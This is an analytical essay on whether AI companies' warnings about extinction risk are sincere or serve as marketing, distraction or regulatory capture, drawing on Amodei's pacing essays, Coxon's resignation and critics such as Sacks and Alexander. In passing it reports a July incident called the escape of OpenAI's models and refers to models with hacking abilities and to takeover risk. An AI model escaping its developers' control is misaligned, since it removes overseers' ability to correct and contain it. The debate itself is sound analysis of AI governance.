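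Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risk may be real and thinks a warning can be honest and still work as advertising. The technology critic Paris Marx is more dismissive, arguing in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories about rogue AI attract the press and impress investors, and that the greater threat is the damage the companies do to the environment.

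This argument is weakest where it assumes that a dangerous AI is also a useful one. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. A model that can break into computers has a skill that a security firm might pay for, but nobody wants an email assistant that might stop obeying them. Warnings about misuse should therefore make better advertising than warnings about loss of control.

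Serazio's own research also counts against a simple version of the charge. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. In advertisements, companies evidently prefer to promise consumers help with everyday tasks. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* suggests they do this because portraying AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, frightens consumers, although it helps raise money. The charge is therefore most plausible as a claim about marketing to investors.

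### Distraction from present harms

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of extinction draws politicians' limited attention away from rules on discrimination or deepfakes, which would soon cost AI companies money. It makes those problems look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. Kayser-Bril considers this a better method than the one American cigarette companies chose in 1953, when the heads of several met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

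Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supports this by pointing to a change in official language. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and then praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

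The order of events fits the charge, but ChatGPT came out between 2021 and 2023 and could have changed how officials talked about AI without anyone planning it. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were only two of its several hundred signatories, and von der Leyen may have been listening to the scientists who signed it. The warnings didn't stop the EU from adopting the AI Act in 2024.

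His argument about motive is stronger. OpenAI lobbied in 2022 for lighter European rules on its existing products, although this was before the extinction statement. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, then launched an AI company within months. The experiments showed little sign of distraction in individual readers, but nobody has run a comparable test on parliaments or newspapers.

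Kayser-Bril says that even the nuclear industry never tried to sell itself by exaggerating its dangers, which he takes to show how new the strategy is. It could equally show that the strategy doesn't work, since other industries with frightening products have had decades to discover it.

### Rules that protect large firms

The best-known advocate of the capture charge is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026. In August he accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to but to stop asking for favours in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to replacing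 product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a product, with an approval process.

Critics argue that safety rules raise costs for everyone, that large firms can bear those costs more easily, and that a slowdown protects the leader's position. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, adds a financial motive. She argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company can't afford for AI to stop being an "effective oligopoly", a market with only a few sellers.

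Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a version of this criticism that is harder to answer because it applies even if Amodei's fear is genuine. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf doesn't want the leading company to decide how fast the industry goes.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing need not lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but it leaves open whether a particular AI law would protect the companies that proposed it. The answer depends on the law's details, some of which Amodei gave in a second essay in November. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness,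 which answers Sacks's objection about liability.

Sacks told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", but the antitrust objection remains, because the law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. His advice is legally safe only if each company stops on its own. Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown, which he says would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sincere leader would want this, because a company that stops alone gives its lead to a rival that may be less careful. Members of a cartel would want it too, so we can't judge from the request whether the leader making it is sincere.

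The distraction and capture charges also predict different behaviour. A company that wants to distract politicians hopes for fewer rules, while one that wants to exclude competitors hopes for more. A company could want both, with light rules on today's products and heavy ones on future products, which is close to what OpenAI asked for in 2022 and 2023. But when California considered a law on the largest future models in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. They were three of the four firms with the most to gain from a protective law, and they evidently didn't think this one would protect them. Anthropic, the fourth, asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

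### Scott Alexander's replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all three stories "clearly false". His first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. He also cites Hinton and Bengio.

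The survey is good evidence that people who don't sell AI share the fear. It doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as company staff, because Alexander doesn't compare the two groups' answers. Hinton is an imperfect example of an outsider, since he worked at Google for about ten years before he resigned.

The science writer Philip Ball offers a possible rejoinder in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He says that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists defer to whoever builds the technology. If so, academics may have absorbed the companies' story. But Ball himself mentions that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed and seven years before Anthropic did. These companies can't have invented the story, though they have certainly helped to spread it.

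Alexander's second reason is that company leaders said the same things before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he had a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a disaster from superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to make AI organisations cooperate. This is close to what he proposed in 2026, so it is very unlikely that he invented his fears to sell shares.

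A long-held belief can't explain why someone speaks at a particular moment, though. Amodei had worried for 13 years before he called for a slowdown. His belief may also have become commercially useful without any dishonesty, because he co-founded a company known for caution and investors who liked that reputation funded its growth. Serazio argues that a warning can sell AI without the speaker intending it, so evidence that the speaker is sincere doesn't refute him.

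Altman's record is harder for both sides to explain. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By late 2023 he was saying that he didn't expect extinction, and he didn't mention it in a 2024 essay about the future of AI. He became more optimistic as OpenAI became more valuable, which is odd if warning of extinction helps sell AI. But his early warnings may have helped him recruit people for a laboratory that promised to be careful, and he had less need of such warnings later.

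His third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and there is plenty of support for this. In a poll that Axios cites, only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, and several heads of AI companies privately said they were nervous about a movement to ban it. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone with a speech about how it might undermine democracy. Companies whose leaders have dismissed the idea of an AI takeover have also done well, including Jensen Huang's Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Jeff Bezos's Amazon.

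However, a strategy can be foolish for an industry and sensible for one firm. Suppose a warning costs the whole industry $10 billion in sales, and the firm that gives it has 30% of the market. Its share of the loss is $3 billion. If its reputation for caution wins it $4 billion of business from rivals, it comes out

4 − 3 = 1

billion dollars ahead. These figures are invented, but they show why the unpopularity of AI in general doesn't settle what a warning does for Anthropic. Axios reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, so its warnings clearly didn't frighten all investors away. Nobody knows whether it would have raised more or less without them.

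### Holding a model back

Companies can also send a message by refusing to release something. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Many newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and many researchers complained of hype. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

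The delay might have prevented some misuse. But two recent computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the model in August, and no widespread harm followed. OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger of this model, even if it was right to practise caution before more capable ones arrived.

OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but it needed money. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and got $1 billion from Microsoft in July. A critic could reasonably cite these dates as evidence that the warning was marketing, although Microsoft might have been just as impressed by the model without it. Alexander's history of the company gives a less cynical explanation, which is that Amodei, then a senior researcher there, constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release.

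In 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, while keeping the model on its own servers. This let the company watch for misuse and charge for every use. Because the decision served both caution and profit, outsiders can infer little from it about which mattered more to OpenAI.

Anthropic made a similar decision in spring 2026, when it limited access to Mythos because criminals might use the model's hacking abilities. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to it. Either Altman had copied a marketing tactic he had just criticized, or he had come to share the concern. His remark is weak evidence in any case, because he was talking about a competitor.

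The charge that warnings are advertising fits the one about Mythos better than it fits talk of extinction, because the Mythos warning describes a skill that buyers want. An exclusive product can also attract the most valuable customers, and Anthropic was soon demonstrating Mythos to members of Congress. But the escape of OpenAI's models that July showed that the warning had substance. Anthropic may have gained from the publicity and still have been right to restrict the model.

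### Coxon, Hubinger and the share offering

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he complained that their safety work was too weak for the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to do so anyway.

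Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day: "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

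That last remark would be strange as advertising. Investors might like to hear that a company's product is powerful, but hardly that the company doesn't know how to control the next one. Hubinger's candour could still improve Anthropic's reputation for honesty. It was probably also more useful to readers than another executive's signature, because he volunteered a fact that embarrassed his employer.

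*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published four days after Coxon's post, set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei stressed that he did not want to halt the training of models.

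In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) called the timing "not subtle" and existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei within hours. Amodei gave two other reasons for the timing: AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the July incident had alarmed him. He may also have needed to answer Coxon, whose post was spreading rapidly. The public record doesn't show how much the coming share sale mattered.

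Amodei also told an interviewer that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, a phrase that CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) put in its headline. Serazio's argument overlooks that this accusation could help Anthropic by making it look like the honest supplier. Nervousness about AI may then lead businesses to buy from Anthropic. Quartz had made a similar point about an earlier essay by Amodei, which it called "a positioning statement".

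Not everyone accepts that positioning. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day it listed its shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If Anthropic's warnings were meant to keep the goodwill of people who worry about AI, they were failing with some of the best-informed of those people.

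In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, Anthropic said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence for either side, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Amodei and Hubinger had already spoken so openly about extinction that leaving it out would have been reckless.

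### What each speaker stands to gain or lose

Everyone in this argument has some interest in how it turns out, including the people who say that there is nothing to fear.

| Speaker | Message | Possible gain | Possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei and other serving executives | Warning | Investment, recruits, a name for caution, helpful rules | Customers, political goodwill, freedom from rules |
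| Hubinger and other staff | Warning | More valuable shares, if fear sells | Less valuable shares, if it doesn't, and perhaps a job |
| Coxon | Warning | Fame, influence | Anthropic shares, a career in the industry |
| Kokotajlo | Warning | Donations, standing as a forecaster | About $2 million in OpenAI shares |
| Hinton | Warning | Public attention | His position at Google |
| Academics | Warning | Grants, publicity | Respect of sceptical colleagues |
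| Campaigning nonprofits | Warning | Donations | Influence, if events discredit them |
| Marx, Emily Bender and other critics | Dismissal | Readers, book sales | Reputation, if the danger proves real |
| Huang and LeCun | Dismissal | Sales, investment, fewer rules | Trust, if the danger proves real |

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff had to stay six before they owned any. If he had stayed, he would have received them at about the time the company went public. Alexander thinks they were probably worth millions of dollars. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, which is true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. If warnings of extinction make all AI companies look more valuable, he might profit from those. This is far-fetched, because he had just accused OpenAI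 of recklessness too. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors, though someone with a grudge would have been tempted to say the opposite.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat after a public outcry, but Kokotajlo couldn't have known that it would. He now has a professional interest in the danger because he runs a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, so his refusal is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he writes now.

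Hinton risked less money relative to his means, since he was 75 and already famous when he left Google. But he was warning about his own life's work, which few scientists would enjoy doing. These three cases show why "former employee" is too broad a category. Mills notes that some researchers who resigned from other AI companies over safety had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares.

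Nonprofits can have financial ties to the companies they criticise. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Yet the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which would probably damage that investment. A financial tie is a reason to examine what a group asks for, but it isn't enough to predict it.

Critics of the warnings seldom ask whether they, too, gain from what they say. Bender, a linguist whom Ball cites approvingly, co-wrote the book *The AI Con*. AlgorithmWatch works on discrimination and automated decisions, subjects that would get more attention if extinction got less. The news site Zeteo commissioned both Marx's sceptical essay and an alarmed one by Nate Soares, and offered them to its paying subscribers, so it could profit from either view.

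Alexander points out that LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But LeCun already argued against the extinction risk at the Munk debate in 2023, before he founded the company. If Amodei's early statements show that he didn't invent a danger to make money, LeCun's should likewise show that profit isn't why he denies one. Huang sells chips to the whole industry and has more to lose than almost anyone from a slowdown, so listeners should discount his reassurance at least as heavily as they discount Amodei's alarm.

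### Evidence that could tell the two apart

An action shows that a company is sincere only if an insincere company would be unwilling to make the same sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead to do the right thing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. A list of the decisions, with an estimate of what Anthropic gave up in each, would let outsiders check Amodei's claim.

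Amodei announced two measurable steps. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after finishing each new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei himself had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

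Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down to 85. He imagines that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of ability. The wait would then add

6 × 14 = 84

days in total. The promise also doesn't stop Anthropic from selling a new model during those two weeks. A company that cared only about its image could easily afford this, so the promise tells us little about Amodei's motives. The six-week delay is better evidence, because it could let a rival catch up. Even so, Anthropic used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security problems, which is work that its customers would want anyway.

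Support for binding rules is another test, and Amodei has met the easier part by calling for regulation in public. In June he asked for government intervention in an interview with ABC News (*Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). In November he listed five elements that a law should contain, including outside audits and a limit on the speed of self-improvement. But companies can praise regulation in general and still fight each bill. The harder test is whether Anthropic backs a specific law with real penalties, and whether its lobbyists take the same position in private as Amodei does in public.

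People who want much more than Amodei does can also help to judge his proposals, because they have no reason to flatter him. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote for Kokotajlo's nonprofit that the essay was a step in the right direction but that AI research should pause as soon as possible. This suggests that the proposals have some substance, because people who had given up so much to criticise the industry would probably have reviewed an empty plan more harshly.

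Political reactions are harder to interpret. Three days after the first essay, Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that President Trump had resisted the call for a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic. Amodei was taking a risk, because a government can badly damage a company. By the end of the month, however, he was at the White House with Trump and other AI executives, and the dispute doesn't seem to have hurt the share sale.

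The most direct way to test whether warnings are advertising is to check whether they raise a company's share price. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait. This is weak evidence that the warning raised the price, because the shares had been rising and falling sharply since the listing, and Reuters, which reported the rise, did not link it to the essay. If a share's daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, it will rise by 8% or more by chance on about 5.5% of days, or about 14 trading days a year.

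Researchers could do better by listing every major warning from a public AI company and comparing its share price on those days with the prices of similar companies. The most informative warnings would be those that came without other news, unlike the one on 30 November, when investors also learned that a model was delayed. To test the effect on customers, researchers could show some corporate buyers a sales presentation, show others the same presentation with a warning about misuse or loss of control, and ask both groups what they would pay. If the warning lowered that amount, a company that kept giving such warnings would look much more sincere.

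Private documents would be the best evidence of motive. Lawsuits against tobacco companies uncovered memos in which executives acknowledged dangers they disputed in public. If AI warnings are marketing, similar documents should show that executives were unworried in private about the dangers they describe in public. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. Alexander quotes a report that in 2017 an adviser Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's executives an internal presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race. Emails from the weeks before Amodei's first essay would be even more useful, because they might show why he chose September 2026.
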